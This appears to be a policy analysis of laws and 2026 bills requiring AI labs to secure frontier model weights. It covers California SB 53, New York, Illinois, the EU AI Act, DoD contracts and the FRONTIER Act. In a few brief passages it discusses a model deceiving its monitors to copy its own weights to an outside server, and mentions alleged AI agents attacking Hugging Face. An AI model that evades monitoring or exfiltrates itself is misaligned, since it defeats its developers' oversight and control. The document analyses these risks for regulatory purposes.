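Any terms requiring a lab to protect its own weights would normally end with the agreement. DoD could ask for a survival clause, which keeps a promise binding after a contract ends and is common in confidentiality agreements. The lab would then have to maintain expensive security for years after DoD's payments stopped, so DoD would probably have to pay for the promise in advance.

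Section 1513 and the Banks–Gillibrand bill share a weakness because both depend on a company's business with DoD. Under the bill, a lab that DoD had excluded would have nothing to report, even if it was training the most capable model in the country.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's 2025 agreement still binds the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that DoD canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told the California court that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The break has not made Anthropic's models less attractive to steal. In April, about a month after the designation, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. The government still wanted that model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from the same month that the National Security Agency and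 NASA had begun using Mythos, and Anthropic offered national security customers free help with it. When access is free, an agency has little to withhold if it wants better protection for the weights.

Once the government has excluded a supplier, it can also no longer use exclusion as a threat. Before February 27, DoD could have offered to renew its business with Anthropic if the company better secured its training cluster. After that, DoD had to repair the relationship before it could ask for anything.

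### Did bargaining over use crowd out security?

The published history of the talks suggests that they were mainly about how DoD could use Anthropic's models. Amodei and the under secretary exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and in them they disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth did not describe its models as unsafe, insecure or open to compromise at the February 24 meeting. DoD raised security after the dispute had become public, but its concern was that Anthropic would sabotage DoD, not that spies would steal from Anthropic.

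The timing supports the same conclusion. On December 18, 2025, the president signed Section 1513, which requires DoD to make AI suppliers protect their weights. Three weeks later, Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract include a standard term on use. DoD enforced his order within two months, even though it lost a supplier whose model Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities". Nearly a year after the law was signed, DoD has not published the security framework.

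That is good evidence of DoD's priorities, but weaker evidence that attention to use displaced attention to security. Court papers from a dispute about use will naturally focus on use, and would contain little about any security terms the parties settled quickly. Much of security is also handled separately. Other officials handled Anthropic's clearance and cloud approvals under existing rules, with no sign of a dispute.

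Crowding out is more likely for terms that existing rules do not supply, such as vetting everyone with access to a commercial model's weights. Someone senior has to ask for those terms, and the lab has to give something up to grant them. A department that uses its leverage to get "any lawful use" has less left for securing the training cluster, and a lab that has just conceded on use will resist a second expensive demand. With only $100 million a year on offer, the department may not be able to get both.

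The dispute could also make labs more guarded about what they tell DoD. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, suppliers would have to report security incidents, weaknesses and worrying behavior by their models to the department. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a lab's lawyers may wonder whether DoD could use such a report as grounds for exclusion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain of their position. Congress could reduce the problem by adding a protection to the bill like the one in the rules on clause 7012, under which an incident report is not by itself evidence that a contractor's security was inadequate. DoD then could not treat a report, on its own, as proof of a supply chain risk.

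## Which laws already bind developers that have no government contract?

California and the European Union already require AI developers to protect their models, whether or not they sell to any government. New York will from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2028. Congress has passed nothing similar. The state and EU laws would bind Anthropic even if it never sold to the Pentagon again. They also cover the weights of models that no agency has bought, which defense contract clauses mostly don't. But the three states let each company choose how strong its security will be, and the EU requires only that it be "adequate".

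### Three kinds of duty

A law can require a company to publish a security plan, to follow that plan, or to reach a set level of security. Suppose a lab's plan says that two people must approve any copying of model weights, and an engineer copies them alone. If the law requires only publication, the lab has not broken it, so long as the lab did not lie. If the law also requires the lab to follow its plan, the lab has broken it. A lab whose plan never mentioned a second approver would break neither law. Only a law that set a level of security, as clause 7012 does by naming SP 800-171, could require that lab to add one.

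| Law | Publish a plan for securing weights | Follow the plan | Reach a level of security | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | No | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | No | January 1, 2028 for the plan and audit; January 1, 2027 for other duties |
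| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A summary at most, under a voluntary code | Under the voluntary code | Yes, an "adequate" level | August 2, 2025 |

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or have started training one and intend to pass that threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

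The security duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a lab cannot avoid the duty by moving its models into a small subsidiary. Funding does not count, so a start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing could train a model as capable as OpenAI's without publishing a security plan.

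A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, most of them about assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The seventh is how it protects "unreleased model weights" from tampering or unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties".

"Internal or external parties" includes the lab's own staff, contractors and cloud providers. The duty also applies wherever the company keeps the weights, so a plan that covered only a military enclave would not be enough.

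The California Legislature did not define "unreleased". The word could cover only models that the public cannot use yet, such as the successor on a lab's training cluster, or it could also cover any other weights that the company has not given away, such as those behind a public chatbot. The broader reading is better, because "unreleased" describes the weights and not the model, and because a thief gains as much from copying a popular model as from copying an unfinished one.

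SB 53 has a small gap at the start of training. It defines a model weight as part of a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A half-trained successor may not have reached that threshold, so a lab could argue that the plan doesn't cover its early versions. The argument fails if the lab builds the successor by further training an older model, because the older model's computation also counts toward the threshold.

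The seventh subject does not mention training code, data or the methods in engineers' heads, which a lab needs to protect. It also leaves out unauthorized use of a model, as opposed to changing or copying its weights, so it probably would not cover the April breach at Anthropic.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" security, which a few general paragraphs might satisfy. The company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed public account of a lab's defenses would help attackers, but it also means that readers of the published plan may not be able to tell a strong defense from a weak one.

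### What it means to follow the plan

The duty to comply with the framework is the part of SB 53 that matters most for security. It turns formerly voluntary promises into legal obligations, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also makes ambitious promises riskier, because a lab would break California law by missing a security level it had promised, such as RAND's SL4, but not by leaving the level unspecified. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use RAND's levels as recommendations to the whole industry, which a single company would find hard to violate.

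The first public dispute over SB 53 was about wording of this sort. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed the model could not work alone for that long. The safeguards concerned the model's behavior, not the theft of its weights, but a plan for protecting weights could contain the same kind of condition.

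The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its own internal policies before its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53.

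SB 53 lets a company change its plan without anyone's approval, so a lab could lower its standards for protecting weights and remain within the law. The company must review its plan at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its plan, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

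### Which thefts of weights must a company report?

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report "critical safety incidents" to California. These include unauthorized access to, modification of, or removal of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and used it without causing death or injury, the lab would not have to report the theft under that heading.

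Another kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The definition includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so a disaster caused by stolen weights could qualify, but the developer would report it only after it happened.

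A model that steals its own weights may be easier to bring within the law than a spy who steals them. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is harmed, when the model uses it outside a test to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That definition could cover a model that tricked its monitors in order to copy itself to an outside server, but it would not cover a human who tricked them for the same purpose.

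The company must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition does not create a duty to report, but it helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An employee who guards a lab's weights could therefore tell the Attorney General that the company was ignoring its own security plan, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. Contractors' staff are less well placed, because the protection is for employees.

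### When SB 53 gives way to a federal contract

California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's federal contract. For example, if a DoD contract barred a lab from telling outsiders about incidents on a classified network, the lab could not comply with both the contract and SB 53's reporting rule, so the rule would not apply to that network.

The exception is narrow because a contract does not conflict with SB 53 if it does not mention the lab's commercial weights or if it requires stronger security than the lab's plan. Conflict is most likely over how the military uses a model. If a lab promised in its framework to include certain safeguards in every model and DoD's contract required a version without them, the promise would not apply to that version.

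SB 53's exception refers to a contract with a "frontier developer", which the law defines as the company that trains the model. If the subsidiaries that signed for OpenAI and Google in 2025 don't train models, the exception might not cover their contracts. New York and Illinois have no such exception, so a company there would have to argue that federal law overrides the state's.

### What New York adds

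New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter on security. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version required a large developer's safety protocol to include "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court could have asked whether a lab's protections were reasonable under that version, but the amended act does not contain the word "reasonable".

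The first version also covered models made by spending at least $5 million to "distill" a frontier model, which means transferring its abilities to a smaller one. The amended version has only the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a capable distilled model can fall below it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment replaced the computing-based test for large developers with one based on revenue. The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as California's.

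The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's sentence on unreleased weights word for word and likewise makes the company comply with its framework. The differences are mostly at the edges:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for a few general paragraphs.
- A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. The definition is California's, so stolen weights count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
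- The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, which any widely sold model will be.
- A large developer must file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. A private company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years.

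The list of owners has some bearing on security because New York will now collect some of the facts that the federal government examines before granting a facility clearance, even from labs that have never sought one. But the law does not require the office to act on this information.

New York's new office can write rules, including extra requirements to report or publish information. It could probably ask labs for their full frameworks, or for an account of what they did after an incident. The power to require more information does not obviously let the office require a lab to reach SL3.

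The act does not cover firms that only host or license other companies' models, because they are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's definition has the same effect. If a lab keeps its weights on rented servers, its plan has to address the cloud provider, because these laws impose no duties on the provider.

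### What Illinois adds

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Its thresholds, its definition of a critical safety incident and its sentence on unreleased weights match those in California's law. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file statements with the state's emergency management agency, much as in New York, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The duty to have and follow a framework starts a year later.

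The Illinois law's main new requirement is an annual audit, also starting in 2028. Illinois is the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An outside auditor with no financial interest in the company must check whether it has substantially complied with its duties, including following its own framework. The auditor can see the unredacted framework, which removes some of the difficulty outside readers have under SB 53. If a lab's framework promised two-person approval for copying model weights, an auditor could check whether engineers obtained that approval.

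The audit checks whether a lab follows its plan, not whether the plan is good. If a lab faithfully carried out a weak plan, the auditor would have to report that it had complied, though the report must also assess the lab's internal controls.

Audits also create a risk, since they give outsiders access to descriptions of the lab's defenses. The Illinois General Assembly let companies require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

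### One standard or a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws set a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first view is right about the protection of weights, since the three laws use the same words, but the laws do differ on audits, filings and deadlines.

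Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The laws' effect probably extends beyond that share, because the plan has to cover the company's frontier models generally, and a lab cannot easily protect its weights for Californians while leaving them exposed for everyone else.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change who counts as a frontier developer. These reviews may be useful if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, but only the legislature can change the definition.

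### The EU's duty of adequate security

The EU's AI Act binds American labs that sell their models in Europe, wherever they keep their weights. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

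Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For models already on the European market by that date, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Unlike the state laws, Article 55 requires adequate protection, so a lab that published an honest plan and followed it fully would still be in breach if its protection was inadequate. Article 55 also covers physical infrastructure, including the data center itself, which the state laws cover only as part of protecting the weights. However, the act does not define "adequate" or refer to any scale such as RAND's.

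Much of the detail comes from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the Code can more easily show that it meets Article 55, but one that does not sign must still comply and prove it by other means.

Under the chapter, a signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attackers it means to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The company must then put in place measures that achieve the goal. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, points out that which measures count as appropriate therefore depends on the goal the company sets.

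The measures themselves are much more specific than any in the state laws. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists several for unreleased models:

- an internal registry of every device and location that holds model parameters;
- controls that stop people copying parameters to devices the company does not manage;
- protection for parameters in transit, in storage and in temporary storage;
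- entry to data centers only for staff who need it, with regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices.

The chapter also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could access the parameters, whereas DoD's clauses require such vetting only for people with access to government information. A company can substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective. The duties last until the company lets the public download the parameters or securely deletes them. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

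The chapter also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of model weights, with a first report due within five days. The deadline is two days for incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes. The chapter comes much closer than the three state laws to requiring a lab to tell a government that someone has taken its weights.

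The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to lab security, and Meta refused to sign the Code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also shape the minimum standard of practice that people elsewhere expect of frontier developers. That could affect developers in the United States even without a new law, because SB 53 calls for companies to explain how their frameworks incorporate international standards and industry best practice.

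### Military and internal models in Europe

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or that anyone uses, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It would not cover a version of a model built only for a classified network. The exclusion depends on the use, not the customer, so a lab's commercial model stays covered even if the Pentagon also buys it. This is almost the reverse of clause 7012, which covers the military's enclave but not the service the lab offers the public.

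According to the act's preamble, its rules on models do not cover one that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab might therefore keep its best model to itself, use it to speed up its own research and argue that Article 55 does not apply. This gap could become large if Thiergart and colleagues are right that internal use will account for more of a frontier model's value. The state laws do not have this gap, because their frameworks cover a lab's frontier models whether or not it deploys them. They also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

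### The federal effort against the state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to push back against state AI laws. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order called for a task force of government lawyers to challenge laws the administration considered onerous, and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules conflicted with its aims. The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026.

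The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court must find the law unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law, or Congress must override it. SB 53 already allows for an override by Congress, since under one of its last clauses it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Free speech is one likely ground for a lawsuit, because the First Amendment limits a government's power to force companies to publish information. Alston & Bird note that California's law requires companies to disclose a broader range of information that they have traditionally kept internal, such as risk assessments and plans for reducing risk. A plan for securing weights is the same kind of information.

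Winning on that ground might not end the security duty. SB 53 requires a company to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework, and directs courts to keep whatever remains valid if they strike down part of the act. A court could therefore strike down the publication requirement and leave companies with private plans that they still had to follow. It is unclear how the state would enforce plans it could not easily see.

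The government could also argue that the laws burden trade between states, since a lab in Texas has to comply with New York's law. A 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's rules on the sale of pork made that argument harder to win against a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. The near-identical wording of the three laws weakens the argument further.

None of this has yet displaced the laws. SB 53 remains in force, and no court appears to have blocked any of the three as of early December 2026. Illinois passed its act seven months after the order. Colorado repealed its broad AI act in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower one, but the repealed act covered automated decisions, not the security of frontier models.

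Congress is the greater threat to the state laws. Two House members released a draft bill in June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also impose federal duties on large developers. It had not reached a floor vote by late September, Mills reports.

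The executive order told officials drafting a federal override to exempt state rules on child safety, AI computing infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. A state that lost its power to regulate labs could still write security terms into its contracts to buy their models, though those terms would bind only the labs that wanted its business.

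## What would the federal bills of 2026 require of every frontier developer?

Congress has not passed a security law that applies to every frontier developer, but it has several bills before it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would make large developers publish a plan for securing their model weights and follow it, much as California already does. It would go further than the state laws by requiring every frontier developer to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, and by having the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for the plans. Those requirements could become the first American security standard for labs that do not sell to the government, though the text is ambiguous.

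Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with four colleagues. They developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, which they released in draft in June, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the same day. LegiScan's bill record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of September.

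Trahan has since revised the July version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the July version would have overridden stronger state laws, but the revised version does not. Other provisions may have changed too.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill uses the same compute threshold as California, New York and Illinois. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Larger companies fall into higher tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

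| Tier | Test for the tier | Main duties that affect security |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report stolen weights and other critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework that covers weights, hire an outside auditor every year and register with Commerce |
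| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate |

The money tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates, so a lab could not avoid them by moving its models into a subsidiary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would fall in the top tier.

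The state laws require a security plan only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the June draft used the same figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That threshold exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales. The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap, because it counts a developer as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. A lab that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million in three years would have to report a theft of its weights but would not need a plan to prevent one.

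The tiers do not depend on government sales. Anthropic would have the same duties whether or not the Department of Defense (DoD) ever bought from it again. Cloud providers and staffing firms would have no duties of their own unless they also trained frontier models, even though their employees may have access to a lab's weights.

The Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. When choosing a threshold, the department would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers train equally dangerous models with less computation. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold.

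### What the plan must contain

Section 4 of the bill would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework would have to include information on nine subjects, the seventh of which is "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

California's term "unreleased" left unclear whether the weights behind a public chatbot were covered. The term "nonpublic" includes them, because customers can use the model but cannot download its weights. The framework must therefore cover the servers that run a lab's public models, as well as models that the lab uses only internally.

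The bill keeps two of the gaps in California's law. A partly trained successor might not yet count as a frontier model, and the list of subjects leaves out training code, data and methods.

There is no exception for federal contracts, as there is in California's law. A lab would need a framework that covers its military models as well as its commercial ones. It could delay publishing its separate report on a new model if the customer's confidentiality terms rested on security or national security, but would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time it delivered the model.

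A company could redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity, but it would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department. California has no equivalent requirement. Officials could compare labs' security plans, which readers of the redacted versions could not do, but holding those plans would give foreign intelligence services a strong reason to break into the department.

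### Could the Commerce Department set a security standard?

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to cover every subject on the list, including the protection of weights, and the under secretary would have to review them at least once a year.

Developers must comply with their own frameworks. If the rules required every framework to include a commitment to stop insiders and organized criminals from copying the developer's model weights, which is roughly RAND's SL3, that commitment would therefore bind every developer. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a company similarly sets a security goal and then has to achieve it.

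A developer could make two arguments against such a rule. The better one is that Section 4 requires only "information relating to how" the company secures its weights. On that reading, Commerce could require the company to describe its security more fully but not to improve it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives this reading some support, because it calls the under secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow".

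The other argument is that Section 4, which carries the penalties for bad frameworks, never mentions the Commerce rules. Trahan's summary states that frameworks must conform to the rules, but the July text does not include that requirement. A court would probably reject this argument, since minimum requirements that nobody had to meet would be pointless. Congress could answer both arguments by adding a sentence requiring developers to meet the under secretary's security requirements.

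*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, objects that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office that must do all this work. The July text also provides no money for the office apart from registration fees, which may cover only the cost of registration. Still, the 180-day deadline improves on Section 1513, which orders DoD to set security requirements for its AI suppliers but sets no deadline.

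### Reporting stolen weights

The bill is much stricter on incidents than the state laws, which count a theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under the bill, any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights counts as an incident.

If a spy copied a finished but unreleased model from a lab's training cluster, the lab would have to report the theft to the under secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it happened. Clause 7012, the standard defense cybersecurity clause, has the same deadline but would not cover that cluster.

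The definition still leaves out several kinds of loss:

- A spy who took training code or methods but no weights would not trigger a report.
- Neither would a failed attempt to copy weights, however serious.
- The April breach at Anthropic probably would not count, because the unauthorized group reportedly used a model and did not reach its weights. "Loss of control" of a model is also an incident, but the bill does not define the phrase.

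The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Gillibrand's S. 4656, does count attempts, and it also covers a model's attempts to copy its own weights. But the bill applies only to companies that supply frontier models to DoD, and it has been with the Armed Services Committee since June 2.

The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public, such as a contractor's engineer who noticed a theft, send confidential reports to Commerce. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. More officials could then check a company's account, but more offices would also hold details of which lab had just lost its weights and how.

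### What the licensed verifiers would judge

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, an outside assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. Licensing would depend partly on the assessor's independence from the AI industry.

All large developers would need an annual audit, which resembles the one in Illinois and checks only whether a company follows its framework. The verifier, by contrast, would have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so it could criticize a weak plan even if the lab had followed it. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections.

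The bill does not directly order the developer to make those corrections. It leaves Commerce to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules would determine whether a developer must follow a verifier's security advice or only risks embarrassment by ignoring it.

The verifier also does not apply a security standard, but judges protection "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

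A theft that only helped a rival state catch up would not count as a catastrophe, even if the weights had cost billions of dollars to produce. A very useful model could also pass with weaker protection than a less useful one that would be equally dangerous if stolen. But the definition does include risks from how a developer stores a model, so a verifier would have to consider what thieves could do with the weights. This should lead to strict security for a model that could help them build biological weapons.

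Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply only in the absence of "specified safeguards or security measures", so the secretary could forbid a lab to continue training a dangerous model until it moved the weights to better-protected servers. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the lab to continue, which could include a cloud provider. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

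### The effect on state laws

The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. For model weights, the federal requirements would have roughly made up for the state ones they displaced, since companies would still have had to publish and follow a plan and would have had to report many more thefts.

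The federal rules would not have covered some companies, however. For example, a large retailer might train one frontier model and spend $400 million on AI over three years. Its revenue would put it under California's rules on security plans, but its AI spending would be too low for the federal ones. If the federal act displaced California's law, the retailer would not be required to have a security plan.

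The three areas do not include the protection of weights. A state law requiring every developer to reach SL3 would impose a duty to be secure rather than a duty to disclose, hire an auditor or report, so it might have survived even the July version. No state has passed such a law. The bill also expressly allowed states to set terms for their own purchases of AI.

Trahan's revised version and the two newest competing proposals all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

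### Bills that would let the government block a model

The FRONTIER Act competes with the MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model.

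A license to release a model comes late for protecting its weights, which are on the lab's servers throughout training and testing. A spy could copy them before the lab applies for approval. The American AI Security Act, another 2026 proposal, has the same problem because it would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Blocking the release of an unsafe model does not protect its weights either, since the lab still holds them.

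Licensing could improve security if the regulator made protection during training a condition of approval. Developers would then have a strong reason to comply, because a delayed launch could cost them far more than a fine.

Senate leaders have been working on their own bill. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The draft would also override state AI laws. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable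 steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of care could be a real security standard, though a vague one. If a model could design a pathogen and a lab left its weights on a poorly guarded server, the secretary could argue that the lab had not taken reasonable steps. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar reasonableness test, which the legislature later removed. But the senators have published no text, and the reported terms do not mention theft of weights.

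By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to come after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, published separate principles on October 7 that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

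A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Federal examiners inside the labs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from November 2026, is the most direct proposal for a security standard, though it is not yet a bill. It proposes a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months, modeling it on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

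Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and test whether the companies' safeguards "match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse". Because they would review safeguards while a lab was building a model, their work would cover the training cluster.

The paper compares this with the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside weapons plants and oversee production as it happens. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the Pentagon's inspectors are there as representatives of the buyer, and a lab with no defense contract has not agreed to let them in. Congress would need to create that right of entry by law. The paper's other models, the oversight of big banks and nuclear power plants, are closer to what it proposes, because the government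 supervises those businesses even when it is not a customer.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act's frameworks, the hazard scale would be a security standard, because the government would decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. The scale would be difficult to write, especially in six months, because RAND's experts disagreed about what it takes to stop the strongest attackers. Its levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that was valuable to a competitor but not dangerous in these ways might get a low rating.

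| Proposal | What it would mean for weight security | Standard or disclosure? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A published plan that the developer must follow, and reports of theft within 72 hours | Mostly disclosure, unless Commerce writes a standard into its rules | House bill; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Security could become a condition of a license | Depends on the licensing terms | New Senate bill |
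| SAFE AI Act | Evaluations by a Commerce regulator, which might include security | Depends on the evaluations | House discussion draft |
| Senate leaders' draft | Reasonable steps against catastrophic risk | A general standard | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |
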